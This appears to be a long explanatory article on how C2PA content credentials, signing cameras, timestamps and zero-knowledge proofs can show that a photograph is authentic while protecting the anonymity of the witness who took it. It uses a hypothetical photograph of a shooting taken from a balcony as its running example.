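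According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, although commonly used validators did not check for revoked certificates by default. Nikon's decision still hurt honest users. Signatures from that period no longer distinguished a real photograph from a fake like the pug in a cockpit, so Nikon withdrew support for all of them. If the balcony resident had used a Z6 III in the first days of September, the newsroom could have published a picture with a working credential and learned within weeks that Nikon had withdrawn support for it. A government that wanted to call the picture fake could then have cited Nikon's decision.

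*Semantic Non-Assembly* argues that extracting credentials from certified security chips is expensive and compromises only one device at a time, so compromising devices in bulk is uneconomic. That may well be true of the chips, but Horshack didn't need to extract any credentials. His method worked because of firmware that Nikon had offered to every Z6 III owner.

### Does the reader need to know which phone it was?

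To judge whether a camera made the balcony picture, a reader needs to know that the key sat in a tamper-resistant chip and that the app was genuine. Both are true of every Pixel 10 in good order, so the proof only needs to show that the picture came from a genuine phone of that model. Identifying the particular phone would not make the picture any more likely to be real, and it would help the police find the resident.

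Bray shows that Google's credential identifies the device only as "Pixel camera". It lists the source type as "computational capture", meaning that software built the picture from the sensor's data and, in Google's case, that no generative AI took part. Google also uses a new key and certificate for each photograph. Apple puts the same signature on every Reference Image and promises that outsiders cannot tell whether two of these images came from the same phone.

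The Nikon case is a reason to name the camera model in the file, even though doing so shrinks the anonymity set. Readers who heard about the fault needed to know which pictures came from a Z6 III. If the file listed only "an approved camera", they would depend on the issuer to revoke the right certificates and on their validator to detect the revocation.

The issuer still has to check each phone, because otherwise a forger could generate keys on a laptop and get certificates for them. Google's issuer therefore receives the phone's attestation and new public key and, like any server, the internet address that the request came from. Lynch and Hanna write that a more common approach would be to make users sign in to an account. Google rejected it because it would leave a record on its servers connecting people to their certificates. Lynch and Hanna say that Google's issuer follows a strict policy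 of not logging addresses or similar details.

The resident can't check whether Google follows that policy. The issuer sees the same public key that later appears in the published file, so anyone who kept a log of keys and IP addresses could trace the photograph to an internet connection.

Apple's servers must identify each sensor to check its signature. Apple says that nobody, including Apple, can see the data these servers process. But the fraud check keeps a running score for each sensor, and Apple can revoke all the images from a sensor whose readings drift too far from what is physically plausible. Some part of the system must therefore be able to link a finished picture to the sensor that took it. Apple says it can revoke fraudulent images without exposing the photographer's identity, but for now the resident has to take that largely on trust.

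### True recordings with no device claim

Two floors below the resident, a neighbour films the same shooting on a five-year-old phone. The video is steadier and shows the soldiers' faces, but it has no device claim. If the phone lacks the necessary hardware, an update can't add a claim of the same strength. A new signing camera might not have helped either, because Sony's service for individuals and Apple's mode cover only still pictures. From 2028, California's AI Transparency Act will require camera and phone makers to offer an option to record provenance, but only on new devices for sale in the state.

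Google wants people to sort media by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made, rather than by whether it is AI. Lynch and Hanna defend this with research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on some AI-made content wrongly assume that everything unlabelled is real. The neighbour faces the opposite mistake, because people used to seeing proof may distrust a video without it, as the World Privacy Forum warned.

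*Semantic Non-Assembly* acknowledges the imbalance, particularly in legal and regulatory settings, but argues that organisations whose hardware doesn't take part are no worse off than without the system. That seems too optimistic for the neighbour, because if content credentials didn't exist, nobody could have asked why the video had none.

Apps can narrow the gap. WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which develops privacy software, began building capture tools about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. Their work became ProofMode. Gregory recalls arguing at the time that every camera should have such a mode, and raising the idea with Apple around 2016. Other Android developers can now use the same attestation as Pixel Camera on phones whose hardware supports it. The neighbour would have had to install such an app before the soldiers arrived,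 and the police might find it on the phone.

If the resident's signed photograph and the neighbour's unsigned video show the same soldiers in the same positions, an editor can use the photograph to support the video. The government would then have to explain away two recordings from different phones.

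## Proving that a recording was not altered, or only in permitted ways

Even if readers accept that a phone took the balcony photograph, the government can still say that somebody altered it afterwards, perhaps by adding rifles to the soldiers' hands.

The newsroom could make three claims in reply. The strictest is that no bit of the file has changed since the phone signed it. A looser claim is that no pixel has changed, which allows changes to the metadata stored beside the picture, such as a copyright line. The loosest is that the picture has changed only through harmless edits such as cropping.

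A newsroom that wants to protect people can usually claim only that its edits were harmless, not that the photograph is unaltered. Police could identify the protesters by their faces and use the balcony railing to find the building, so the editor crops the frame and obscures the faces before publication. Either edit means the photograph no longer matches the phone's hash, and the check fails just as it would if the editor had painted in a rifle.

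### Trusting the editing program

As with the balcony crop, C2PA has the newsroom's editing program sign the new version with a list of the edits. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls C2PA a "declarative" system, in which a valid signature shows who signed the statements but not that they are true. If somebody removes a body from the picture and the program lists only a crop and a brightness change, a reader without the original will see a valid signature and two harmless edits.

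The reader therefore has to trust that the program records every edit and that nobody else can use its signing key. *Trust Nobody* (Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attacker who extracts the key or finds a bug in the software could obtain valid signatures on false edits. A camera, the Nikon Z6 III, had a fault of this kind. *VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh, 2025) adds that open-source editing programs typically cannot protect a signing key, so it is unclear how newsrooms that use them could take part.

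C2PA's trust model suggests running the editing software inside protected hardware. In *VIMz*, Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh object that the reader must then trust the hardware too, and that researchers have found attacks on well-known hardware of this type, such as Intel's SGX.

### How well C2PA detects changes

Golaszewski and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Nine of the eleven authors are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). The others are Edward Zieglar of the National Security Agency and Neal Krawetz, a forensics specialist who, according to UMBC, has evaluated C2PA since 2021.

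They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They also formally analysed the core protocols, describing them mathematically to work out what an attacker could do.

C2PA's own two security goals are detecting tampering with a credential and detecting changes to the file outside the exclusion range, which the researchers call "weak file integrity". They argue that any provenance system needs three more goals:

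- The camera and the validator should agree on the timestamp.
- Validators that use the same specification version and trust lists should agree on whether a claim is valid.
- Validators should detect a change to any bit of the file, which the researchers call "strong file integrity".

They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five. They consider it a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

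C2PA never claimed to meet the three added goals. The criticism that it falls short of its own two goals is more damaging, but that criticism depends largely on stolen or misused keys. Validators don't have to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, so a forger with a compromised key can sign a fake that passes validation. If the key is secure, the hash should still expose changes that anyone else makes to a signed photograph.

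The other findings concern how reliable validators' results are. Golaszewski and colleagues found images that one widely used tool labelled valid and another labelled invalid. They attribute these contradictions partly to the conformance programme, which sets no security requirements for validators and relies largely on what companies report about their own products. Results can also change over time. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. If the same thing happened to the balcony photograph, the government could present the failure as evidence of tampering.

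C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. The researchers last revised the study in June 2026, before version 2.5 came out.

### The bytes that the hash leaves out

The exclusion range has to contain the manifest, but the specifications also let software exclude other parts of the file, such as ordinary metadata. Golaszewski and colleagues showed that anyone can change the excluded bytes without invalidating the signature. They altered the GPS position in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false position.

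C2PA allows the larger range to protect privacy. If a phone excludes its location metadata from the hash, the newsroom can delete the coordinates and the phone's signature stays valid, which is what the balcony resident needs. But anyone else who handles the file can also write in new coordinates, and the validator will not detect the change.

The researchers want the hash to protect the whole file and suggest using additional signatures to handle later removals. C2PA's redaction of assertions already works somewhat like this inside the manifest, where the newsroom signs a record of what it removed.

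The demonstration undermines the claim that no bit of a file has changed, and any claim that relies on excluded metadata. The claim that no pixel has changed is unaffected, because the hash still covered the picture. An editor who receives the resident's original can therefore use the signature to check the image, but should not trust a location just because it appears in a file that passes verification.

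### Proving the edit

A zero-knowledge proof could support the claim about harmless edits without requiring readers to trust the editing program. The newsroom would publish the edited picture with a proof attached in place of the program's signature. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, write the statement in a form that other systems share. The newsroom proves that it knows an original picture *I* and a signature *σ* for which

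*Iₜ* = *T*(*I*)  and  Verify(*vk*, *I*, *σ*) = 1

Here *Iₜ* is the published picture, *T* is the edit and *vk* is the camera's public key, and readers can see all three. The original and its signature are the hidden value. The left equation holds if applying the edit to the original gives exactly the published picture, and the right one holds if the camera signed that original with its key.

For the balcony photograph, *T* might mean "keep this rectangle and fill these four areas with black". A forger who wanted to add a rifle would need a signed original that already had a rifle in it. The reader's browser would check both the proof and whether *T* is an acceptable edit. Datta and colleagues suggest using the Associated Press's list of acceptable edits. A newsroom that hides faces would need a list that allows hiding them.

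Datta and colleagues call this arrangement "glass-to-glass security" because the reader trusts only the camera and its key, not the editor or the publisher. They do not address stolen camera keys or photographs of screens, which are as much of a problem as before.

Cropping can also mislead. In their example, somebody crops Alice out of a picture of Alice and Bob and claims that Bob was alone. The government could claim that armed protesters stood just outside the published frame. The newsroom could prove that its crop came from a signed photograph, but it couldn't refute the accusation without showing more of the original, which might include the railing.

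### Why the hash is the hard part

Naveh and Tromer introduced the idea in 2016 with PhotoProof, which they tested on images of 128 by 128 pixels. In 2022 Kang and colleagues reached 1280 by 720 pixels (0.9 megapixels) with ZK-IMG. Dziembowski and colleagues report that ZK-IMG needed more than 21 minutes and about 305 GB of memory on a 64-core server to prove a single sharpening edit. The signing cameras on sale at the time produced pictures of about 33 megapixels.

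Most of the computation in the proof comes from hashing the original, not from the edit. The camera signs a hash of the whole original, so the proof has to cover the hashing of all 90 MB even if the newsroom keeps only a tenth of the frame. Proof systems express a computation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. SHA-256, the usual hash, consists mainly of logical operations on bits, each of which takes many such steps. Datta and colleagues judged a SHA-256 proof for a 30-megapixel picture practically infeasible.

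They designed VerITAS around a hash that suits proofs better. The camera lists the red values of all 30 million pixels in a column *v* and multiplies it by a fixed table of random numbers, *A*, with 128 rows:

*h* = *A* · *v*  (mod *q*)

where *q* is the prime. The result, *h*, is only 128 numbers long. A second hash function, Poseidon, shortens it to 32 bytes. The camera does the same for green and blue, then signs. Mathematicians believe that nobody can feasibly find two different columns with the same *h*, provided that the values in them are small. The proof therefore also has to show that every value lies between 0 and 255, as colour values do.

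To check the multiplication without comparing all 128 rows, the verifier picks a column *r* of 128 random numbers and checks a single equation, *r*ᵀ*h* = (*r*ᵀ*A*) · *v*, which adds up the rows with random weights. If any number in *h* is wrong, the equation has only a negligible chance of holding. The newsroom can't wait for each reader to pick random numbers, so it derives them by hashing the proof as it builds it, and the same proof then works for every reader.

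On a machine with 131 GB of memory, the proof for a 30-megapixel picture took 24 minutes and 57 GB to produce, but a reader would need more than three minutes to check it. A second version took 60 minutes and 72 GB, and a reader could check it in about a fifth of a second. The proof is 28 KB. Proving the edit adds one to six minutes in most of Datta and colleagues' tests, another 100 to 200 KB, and about two seconds of checking in a browser. They estimate that the second version costs $2.42 a picture on Amazon's cloud service.

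Renting a powerful machine is cheap for a newsroom, but Della Monica and colleagues point out that it means uploading the confidential original. In the balcony case, the uncropped picture, with the faces and the railing, would be stored on another company's server.

### Making the proof on a laptop

Della Monica and colleagues divide the picture into tiles. The camera hashes each tile with some random data, combines the hashes in a tree, and signs the hash at the top. Like the salt in C2PA's assertions, the random data prevents anyone from confirming a guess at an easily guessed tile, such as plain blue sky. The newsroom makes a separate proof for each tile, so the memory it needs depends on the size of a tile instead of the whole picture. If it crops the picture, it can skip tiles outside the frame. Proving a 30-megapixel picture took about 41 minutes and less than 4 GB of memory.

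Dziembowski and colleagues note that working tile by tile can introduce errors when an image is blurred or resized. These edits use each pixel's neighbours, and a pixel at the edge of one tile has neighbours in another.

VIMz works through a picture row by row and folds the check for each row into a running check on all the rows before it. It needs only enough memory for one step at a time. Proving a crop of a 33-megapixel picture took 46 minutes and 3.9 GB of memory, and proving a resize took 49 minutes and 9.5 GB. Each proof was about 10 KB and took less than a second to check. Blurring is slower, and proving a blur over an 8-megapixel picture took 68 minutes on a mid-range laptop. Rotation doesn't suit the method, because it scatters the pixels of one row over many others.

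Greiner and colleagues treat an edit as arithmetic on the table of pixels. To black out a face, for instance, they multiply the face's pixels by 0 and all the others by 1. Several such edits can be combined into one, so a crop followed by a conversion to greyscale needs only one proof. The prototype supports cropping and greyscale conversion, but not yet blacking out. *Combating Fake News with Cryptography in Quantum Era* (Iavich, 2025) proposes another successor to VerITAS, meant to withstand quantum computers.

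Greiner and colleagues also ran all four systems on the same laptop, which had 36 GB of memory. Each system had to prove that a signed picture had been cropped by half. The first three rows give results for a 33-megapixel picture. VerITAS ran out of memory above 4 megapixels, so its row gives the result at that size.

| System | Time to make the proof | Memory | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
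| HyperVerITAS | 6.7 minutes | 27 GB | 363 MB | 63 seconds |
| Trust Nobody | 30 minutes | 3.1 GB | 129 KB | 5 minutes |
| VIMz | 112 minutes | 9.4 GB | 11 KB | 0.5 seconds |
| VerITAS (4 megapixels) | 4.5 minutes | 27 GB | 940 KB | 19 seconds |

HyperVerITAS is by far the fastest at making proofs, but its 363 MB proof is several times the size of the original picture, and few people would download that to check a news photo. A variant of the system has proofs of about 55 KB, but on the same laptop it ran out of memory above 8 megapixels. VIMz takes the newsroom nearly two hours to make a proof, but readers can check it with almost no effort, so it seems the better choice for a picture that thousands of people may want to check.

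The times are uncertain. VIMz's developers measured 46 minutes for a similar crop and found their system faster than Trust Nobody, whereas Greiner and colleagues found VIMz almost four times slower. The teams used different machines and slightly different tasks, and each had developed one of the systems it compared.

### The hash in the resident's phone

The fast systems need the camera to sign a special hash, but C2PA devices use SHA-256, and better hardware won't solve this mismatch. If the resident photographed the square with a Pixel 10 today, none of the systems in the table could use its signature.

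Della Monica and colleagues built a second version of Trust Nobody for SHA-256. SHA-256 reads a file in blocks of 64 bytes and passes an intermediate result from each block to the next, so the newsroom can prove a stretch of blocks at a time and keep the intermediate results hidden. This version is about ten times slower, so a 30-megapixel picture would probably take roughly seven hours. That might be acceptable for one photograph of a massacre but not for a newsroom's daily output.

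Datta and colleagues also assume the camera signs raw colour values, but the Pixel signs a compressed JPEG. A proof based on the phone's real signature would have to show that the JPEG was decompressed correctly, too.

Redactable signatures are a much simpler alternative for some edits. They let anyone delete parts of a signed message and still show a valid signature on the rest. Datta and colleagues say these signatures handle cropping very efficiently but can't handle blurring or resizing. The resident needs mainly deletions, since the railing must be removed and black boxes can cover the faces. But the newsroom would still want to shrink the picture for its website, and the phone would have to sign the original with a redactable signature.

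### Video

A proof for the neighbour's video of the shooting would be much harder to produce. Datta and colleagues explain that editing software stores its output in a lossy compressed format, which discards detail to save space. The proof would therefore have to cover the compression as well as the edit, and video files are huge.

Even without compression, video has so many pixels that proving an edit would be slow. One second of ordinary high-definition video, at 30 frames a second, contains about 62 million pixels, nearly twice as many as a 33-megapixel photograph. At HyperVerITAS's speed on the laptop, a one-minute clip would take about 12 hours. For now, an editor who blurs faces in a video has to rely on a trusted editing program or ask viewers to trust the newsroom.

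### What the proofs hide and what they don't

The designers of a zero-knowledge proof decide which facts to hide and which to make public, and the police can see everything public.

VerITAS leaks information about a picture's original colours when it proves a conversion to greyscale. The software computes each grey value as 0.30 × red + 0.59 × green + 0.11 × blue and rounds the result. A pixel with red 120, green 80 and blue 40 gives 87.6, which rounds to 88. To let the verifier check the rounding, VerITAS publishes the remainder. An observer who sees only the 88 knows that the exact value lay somewhere from 87.50 to 88.49. With the remainder, the observer can tell that it was 87.60, which far fewer combinations of red, green and blue produce. Greiner and colleagues, whose own system keeps the remainders hidden, warn that somebody could use them to reconstruct the original picture with high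 fidelity. If a newsroom had removed the colour to disguise a protester's bright jacket, the proof could help somebody restore it.

Datta and colleagues hid the remainders for blurring, since a blur is meant to obscure. But the blur they tested replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 square, which would leave a large face easily recognisable. A proof that the newsroom applied this blur correctly would be sound but would not protect the protester, so covering the face with a solid box is safer.

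The edit is also public. In VIMz, readers can see settings such as the brightness factor and the starting point of an adjustable crop. The police may be able to use these to work out how much of the frame the newsroom removed and from which side. VIMz also publishes a hash of the original, so police who find the original on a seized phone can confirm the match.

Datta and colleagues also want the published picture to keep the original's metadata so that readers can see when and where the camera took it. For the resident, publishing the location would undo the benefit of cropping out the railing. The newsroom would need a version of the proof that also hides the location.

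The largest privacy gap is the camera's public key. VerITAS, as its developers tested it, and both versions of Trust Nobody leave the key visible because the reader needs it to check that a real camera signed the original. Unless the phone uses a new key for each picture, the key would match the one on the resident's holiday photo, even if every pixel outside the crop stayed secret. Datta and colleagues say the newsroom could move the key into the hidden value, and VIMz includes an optional proof that does so.

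## Proving when and where a recording was made

A genuine, unaltered photograph can still mislead if somebody attaches the wrong date or place to it. If the government cannot persuade people that the balcony photograph is AI-made, it can say that the picture shows a riot from three years ago, or another country's army. The newsroom could reply with the date and place in the phone's manifest, but these are easier to falsify than the pixels and are the details most likely to lead the police to the resident.

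### Three times for one photograph

Suppose the resident presses the shutter at 16:42:07, while the government has shut off mobile data. The phone signs the manifest one second later. At 21:15 the connection returns, and the phone gets a trusted timestamp from an online time authority.

A recording's capture time usually comes from the phone's ordinary clock. The owner can set that clock to any date, and the phone will sign the date even if it is wrong.

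The phone can include in its signature what C2PA calls a "claimed time of signing". This is meant for devices that cannot reach a trusted clock. A validator may show this time to the reader but doesn't use it to decide whether the phone's certificate was valid when it signed.

The timestamp, 21:15, is the only one of these times confirmed by an outside party. The phone sends the time authority a hash of its signature on the photograph. The authority adds the current time, signs the two together and sends the result back. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* compares this to a notary service. The authority never sees the picture, but the signature had to exist before it could be hashed, so the timestamp proves that the phone had signed the photograph by 21:15.

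A timestamp therefore establishes the latest time the picture could have been made. It disproves the charge that the newsroom forged the picture the following week, but not the charge that it is three years old, because software could sign an old picture today.

The certificate gives some evidence that a photograph was not taken before a certain date. C2PA requires the phone to include the certificate in the data that the signature covers, so the signature cannot be older than the certificate. If the issuer provided the certificate on Monday, the phone signed the photograph on Monday or later. But to conclude that the phone also took the photograph then, a reader has to trust the camera app to sign only what it has just captured. The capture date therefore depends on the device claim and has the same weaknesses.

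### Why the timestamp has to outlive the certificate

Certificates expire, partly to limit the damage if somebody steals a key. After a certificate expires, a validator cannot tell whether the phone made a signature before the expiry date or a thief made it yesterday with the old key, so it rejects any signature without a timestamp. If there is a valid timestamp, the validator checks whether the certificate was valid at that time instead of today. The timestamp remains valid even after the time authority's own certificate expires, an exception that C2PA makes only for time authorities. A timestamp can also keep a legitimate signature valid if the issuer later revokes the certificate.

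Golaszewski and colleagues found that some signed media stopped validating within months. But US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and a trial over the shooting in the square might not start for ten years.

An online time authority is hard to reach during a shutdown, and using one is risky for the resident because it can see the internet address a request came from. *Add Time Stamp Requirements for Timestamping of CAWG Assertions*, a GitHub post by ScottSPerryCPA for the Creator Assertions Working Group, quotes C2PA rules that require each time authority to disclose how long it keeps its logs, which can serve as evidence. The published photograph contains the timestamp, so a government that obtained the logs might be able to match it to the resident's request.

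### The Pixel 10's offline clock

Google avoided both problems by building a time authority into the Pixel 10. According to Lynch and Hanna, the phone keeps a second clock in a secure environment, separate from the one the owner can change in Android's settings, and synchronises it regularly while online. When the resident presses the shutter, the phone signs its own timestamp, even offline. The capture time, the signing time and the timestamp are then only moments apart.

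The clock keeps time offline only while the phone stays on. If the resident's battery ran out on the second day of an internet shutdown, the phone would presumably have no trusted time until it reconnected. C2PA's rules, as ScottSPerryCPA quotes them, require an on-device authority to try to synchronise at least once every 24 hours, but every attempt would fail during a shutdown. They also require any time authority to stop issuing timestamps if it detects that its clock has drifted beyond its declared accuracy, which should be one second or better.

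An offline timestamp is also less independent than an online one, because the timestamp authority and the signer are parts of the same phone and Google designed both. Someone who doubts that a Pixel signs only real photographs has little reason to trust its clock.

Validators may not accept the timestamp either. Bray's slides from 2025 list the timestamp on a Pixel 10 photograph as "untrusted". They give no reason, but the checking tool's list of time authorities may not yet have included Google's. Under C2PA's rules, a validator ignores a timestamp from an authority it doesn't recognise, so the photograph stops validating when its certificate expires.

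### Replacing a timestamp

In 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues showed that someone who handles a signed file can replace its timestamp without validators detecting the change. When they altered an image's timestamp, the Content Authenticity Initiative's own checking tool displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. They also report that conforming validators may accept conflicting timestamps as valid.

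The cause is that the time authority stamps the finished signature, so the signature cannot cover the timestamp. C2PA stores the timestamp beside the signature, in a part of the file that the phone never signed. Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so a validator cannot tell whether it is the one the phone obtained. In the researchers' formal analysis, the device making the claim and the validator fail to agree on the time.

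The damage is limited because an honest authority stamps only the present time, so a replacement timestamp from one can make a signature look newer but never older. C2PA also tells validators to reject a claim if the stamped time falls outside the certificate's validity period. In the balcony case, government supporters could circulate a copy with a timestamp four days after the shooting and say that the newsroom had needed four days to make the picture. The newsroom could answer by producing its original file, which would show that the signature existed on the day of the shooting, but most readers would see only the copy.

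Someone could also delete the timestamp. The picture would then pass verification only until the certificate expired, which might happen before a court examined it.

Golaszewski and colleagues suggest recording the time in signed, timestamped assertions. The phone's signature covers a hash of every assertion, so changing a time stored in one would break the signature. C2PA and Google have adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but C2PA does not seem to have adopted this one. The researchers list the timestamp problem among the weaknesses of versions 2.2 to 2.4, and version 2.3 still stores the timestamp outside the signed data.

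### A position that anyone can change

The newsroom's evidence of location is the position the phone recorded. On a Pixel 10 Pro, Google's camera app puts that position in an exclusion range, which let Golaszewski and colleagues change it undetected.

It is unclear whether Google has fixed this. According to the researchers' April 2026 summary, the Pixel 10 Pro incorporates some of their suggestions, but the summary doesn't specify which ones, and it describes the location problem in the present tense.

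A phone can avoid the problem by writing its position into an assertion, which the signature protects. The signature shows that the phone recorded those coordinates, but it doesn't show that the phone was there. Camera apps normally get their position from the operating system, so a modified system can supply a false one. *Signing Right Away* proposes taking both time and position from trusted hardware and passing them directly to the secure part of the processor, which would prevent the operating system from interfering. But a GPS receiver calculates its position from radio signals, so if someone imitates those signals, the hardware will sign a false position.

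### How much the newsroom needs to show

An exact position and time can identify the resident almost as surely as a name. Readers need to know only that the photograph was taken in the capital on the day of the shooting. Ordinary redaction deletes the coordinates altogether, which protects the resident but leaves the newsroom with no evidence of location when the government says the picture comes from abroad.

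*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) proposes deleting the position and replacing it with a proof that the position met some condition, such as lying within 50 km of the city hall. Awan and Collomosse work at the University of Surrey, and Collomosse also works at Adobe, which helps to write the C2PA standard.

The newsroom's software would proceed as follows:

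1. It reads the position from the manifest that the phone signed.
2. It makes a zero-knowledge proof that the position meets the condition.
3. It redacts the assertion that contains the position. The assertion's hash stays in the phone's signed claim, as in any redaction.
4. It adds the proof as a new assertion in a new manifest, which the newsroom signs.

The published file then contains three things in place of the coordinates: a commitment *C*, the public settings *θ* and the proof *π*. A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, much like a salted hash. The settings are the reference point and the radius. The proof shows that somebody knows a position *V* and a random number *r* for which

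*C* = commit(*V*, *r*)  and  *P*(*V*; *θ*) = true

Here *P* is the condition, and *V* and *r* are the hidden values. A reader learns that a position inside the circle fits the commitment, but not where in the circle it is.

### Measuring distance inside a proof

Working out the distance between two points on a globe takes sines and cosines, while a proof system works with additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Awan and Collomosse start from the standard formula for the distance *d*:

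*d* = 2*E* · arcsin(√*a*),  where  *a* = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2)

Here, *E* is the Earth's radius, φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the phone and the reference point, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. The distance *d* increases with *a*, so the proof only has to show that *a* is no greater than sin²(*R*/2*E*), where *R* is the radius of the circle, without calculating *d*. Anyone can calculate this limit in advance, and for a 50 km circle it is about 0.0000154.

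Polynomials, which need only multiplication and addition, replace the remaining sines and cosines. A longer polynomial is more accurate but makes the proof more work to produce. Awan and Collomosse tested several on 20,000 random pairs of points and compared them with a simpler method that treats the ground as flat. In 99% of cases, the error was no larger than the table shows.

| Method | City (50 km) | Region (300 km) | Country (1,500 km) |
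|---|---|---|---|
| Flat map | 0.2 m | 51 m | 7.8 km |
| Degree-3 polynomial | 1.4 km | 8.1 km | 43.5 km |
| Degree-5 polynomial | 36 m | 214 m | 1.1 km |
| Degree-7 polynomial | 0.1 m | 0.8 m | 6.8 m |

They chose degree 5 as the best compromise. An error of 36 metres hardly matters for a claim about a city, but an error of 1.1 km could matter near a border. The method widens the limit to allow for the error, so a phone just outside the circle might pass. A circle also fits most countries badly. In a long, narrow country, the newsroom could prove that a photograph came from within 200 km of the capital, but that circle would include parts of neighbouring countries.

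On a MacBook with an M3 Max chip, making the degree-5 proof took 0.64 seconds on average over 100 randomly generated manifests. Checking it took 222 milliseconds, and the proof is 768 bytes. Proving an edit to a photograph takes minutes or hours on similar machines because the software has to process millions of pixels, whereas a position is only two numbers.

PLONK, the proof system they chose, needs a one-time setup that produces public numbers for everyone to use. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from the setup could forge proofs. Groth16, an alternative, produced 256-byte proofs in 0.29 seconds for a simpler condition, but it needs a new setup for every condition. Bulletproofs, another alternative, needs no setup, but checking even that simpler condition took about 1.5 seconds.

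### What the proof takes on trust

The biggest assumption is that the recorded position was true. The proof shows only that the stored coordinates lie in the circle, so it would be just as valid if the phone had recorded a false position. Because the coordinates are hidden, readers couldn't notice something odd about them, such as a position in the middle of a lake. The method also needs a position that the phone signed. If a Pixel 10 Pro photograph holds its position only in the exclusion range, anybody could have changed the coordinates that the newsroom uses in its proof.

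The link between the proof and the phone's record is also weaker than it appears. Awan and Collomosse write that the hash left in the claim binds the original assertion to the proof. But the statement in their definition mentions only the commitment *C*, and does not require the position inside *C* to match the one in the hashed assertion. The published degree-5 proof covers 334 constraints, the elementary arithmetic steps that a proof system checks. That is too few to include computing even one SHA-256 hash, which takes tens of thousands. Under this definition, a dishonest newsroom could commit to a different position and prove that the substitute lies in the capital. The reader has to trust that the newsroom used the phone's own coordinates, which is close to taking its word about the place.

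The newsroom would have to give readers a separate program to check the proof, because today's validators would not check it. C2PA has no standard assertion for zero-knowledge proofs, so the prototype uses a custom one. A validator checks that nobody has altered a custom assertion, but C2PA doesn't require it to understand the contents.

The resident's safety depends on which circles the newsroom chooses and how many. Awan and Collomosse warn that if a service answered any question about distance from a hidden position, somebody could keep asking and gradually narrow down the place. A newsroom could create the same risk by proving in March that the phone was within 10 km of the city hall and in June that it was within 2 km of the port. The police would then search only where the circles overlap. A small circle also leaves fewer positions to guess, which matters if the phone did not add salt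 to the assertion before hashing it.

The picture may reveal more about where it was taken than the circle does. The balcony photograph shows a famous square, so a proof that the phone was within a kilometre of it would give the police almost no new information. But for a close-up of a wounded man against a bare wall, such a proof could reveal even which city the phone was in. The proof also hides only the position, and anyone can still read the phone's certificate.

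### The exact second

Awan and Collomosse's prototypes do not handle time, and nobody seems to have published an equally developed way to prove that a photograph was taken on a certain afternoon without revealing the exact minute. The arithmetic should be easier than for distance, since checking that a number lies between two others needs no sines or cosines. But the exact time can appear in several parts of a manifest, and a newsroom cannot redact all of them.

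The newsroom may remove the assertion that contains the position. The capture time may also appear in the edit history, which C2PA forbids anyone to redact. Redaction works only on assertions, so it doesn't remove the claimed signing time, which is part of the signature, or the trusted timestamp. If the resident's Pixel timestamped the photograph at the moment of capture, the published file will show, to the second, when somebody stood on that balcony, unless the newsroom removes the phone's entire manifest.

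Golaszewski and colleagues found that the phone's signature does not cover the timestamp, a weakness that forgers could exploit. A newsroom could in principle use the same weakness to publish the photograph with a later timestamp. This timestamp would be true but less precise, showing only that the signature existed by Friday. The researchers' fix would stop both forgers and newsrooms from replacing the timestamp, so a witness who needed a vaguer time would depend on the phone maker to record one in the first place.

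## Ways to sign without identifying the signer

To hide the resident's certificate under the current standard, the newsroom has to delete the phone's whole manifest, and with it the evidence that a phone took the picture. Cryptographers have published several designs that would keep the evidence and still hide the person. Four questions separate them:

- Can viewers tell that two files came from the same signer?
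- Can the issuer trace a file to the person or device it certified?
- What can the signer still prove?
- Does the current C2PA standard accept the result?

The balcony resident needs to prove that a real phone took the photograph. Suppose the news agency in Paquin's scenario has 300 photographers. It wants to know only that one of its members took a picture.

C2PA is an obstacle to both because it accepts only X.509 certificates for signing a claim. Paquin calls these "inescapably linkable" because an issuer can always recognise a certificate it gave to a particular device or person. In March 2026 Paquin compared four ways of dealing with this.

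### Self-signed certificates

A signer can act as their own issuer. Software generates a key pair, puts the public key in a certificate and signs the certificate with the private key, which the signer then uses for every picture. C2PA's format allows this, but the certificate doesn't chain to anyone on the trust list, so viewers have to get it some other way. Paquin suggests publishing it on the signer's own website, which would show that the site's owner signed the picture.

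There is no issuer who could trace the signer. But anyone can link all the signer's files, and the signature proves only that the signer holds the key. Paquin considers the method useful only for a Banksy-style artist who wants people to recognise new work without learning who made it.

The balcony resident would gain almost nothing, because a forger could make the same kind of certificate on a laptop and sign an AI-made picture with it. The signature therefore wouldn't help rebut the government's charge. If the agency recorded which member made which key, it would know who took every picture. If members handed in their keys anonymously, it couldn't tell a member's key from an intruder's.

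### One-use certificates on the Pixel 10

A device can also sign with ordinary certificates, using each one only once. For each picture, it generates a new key pair, an issuer on the trust list certifies the public key, and the device retires the key after signing. In an earlier draft of *C2PA Signer Privacy*, Paquin thought this would be hard to deploy because it complicates key management for the signing devices, but Google has built it into the Pixel 10.

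The phone enrols each new key with Google's issuer through device attestation instead of a user account, and Google's own rule is not to log IP addresses. Lynch and Hanna describe this as verifying what is being used without knowing who is using it. Each key signs only one image, a practice Google calls "One-and-Done", so the balcony photograph and the holiday photo would be signed with different keys.

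The phone can sign offline, but its signature covers the certificate, so it must collect certificates before it loses its connection. A resident who took 40 pictures during an internet shutdown would need 40 certificates. Lynch and Hanna don't explain how the phone collects them in advance. If it does so in batches, an issuer that kept records could tell which certificates it had sent together, and therefore which pictures came from the same phone.

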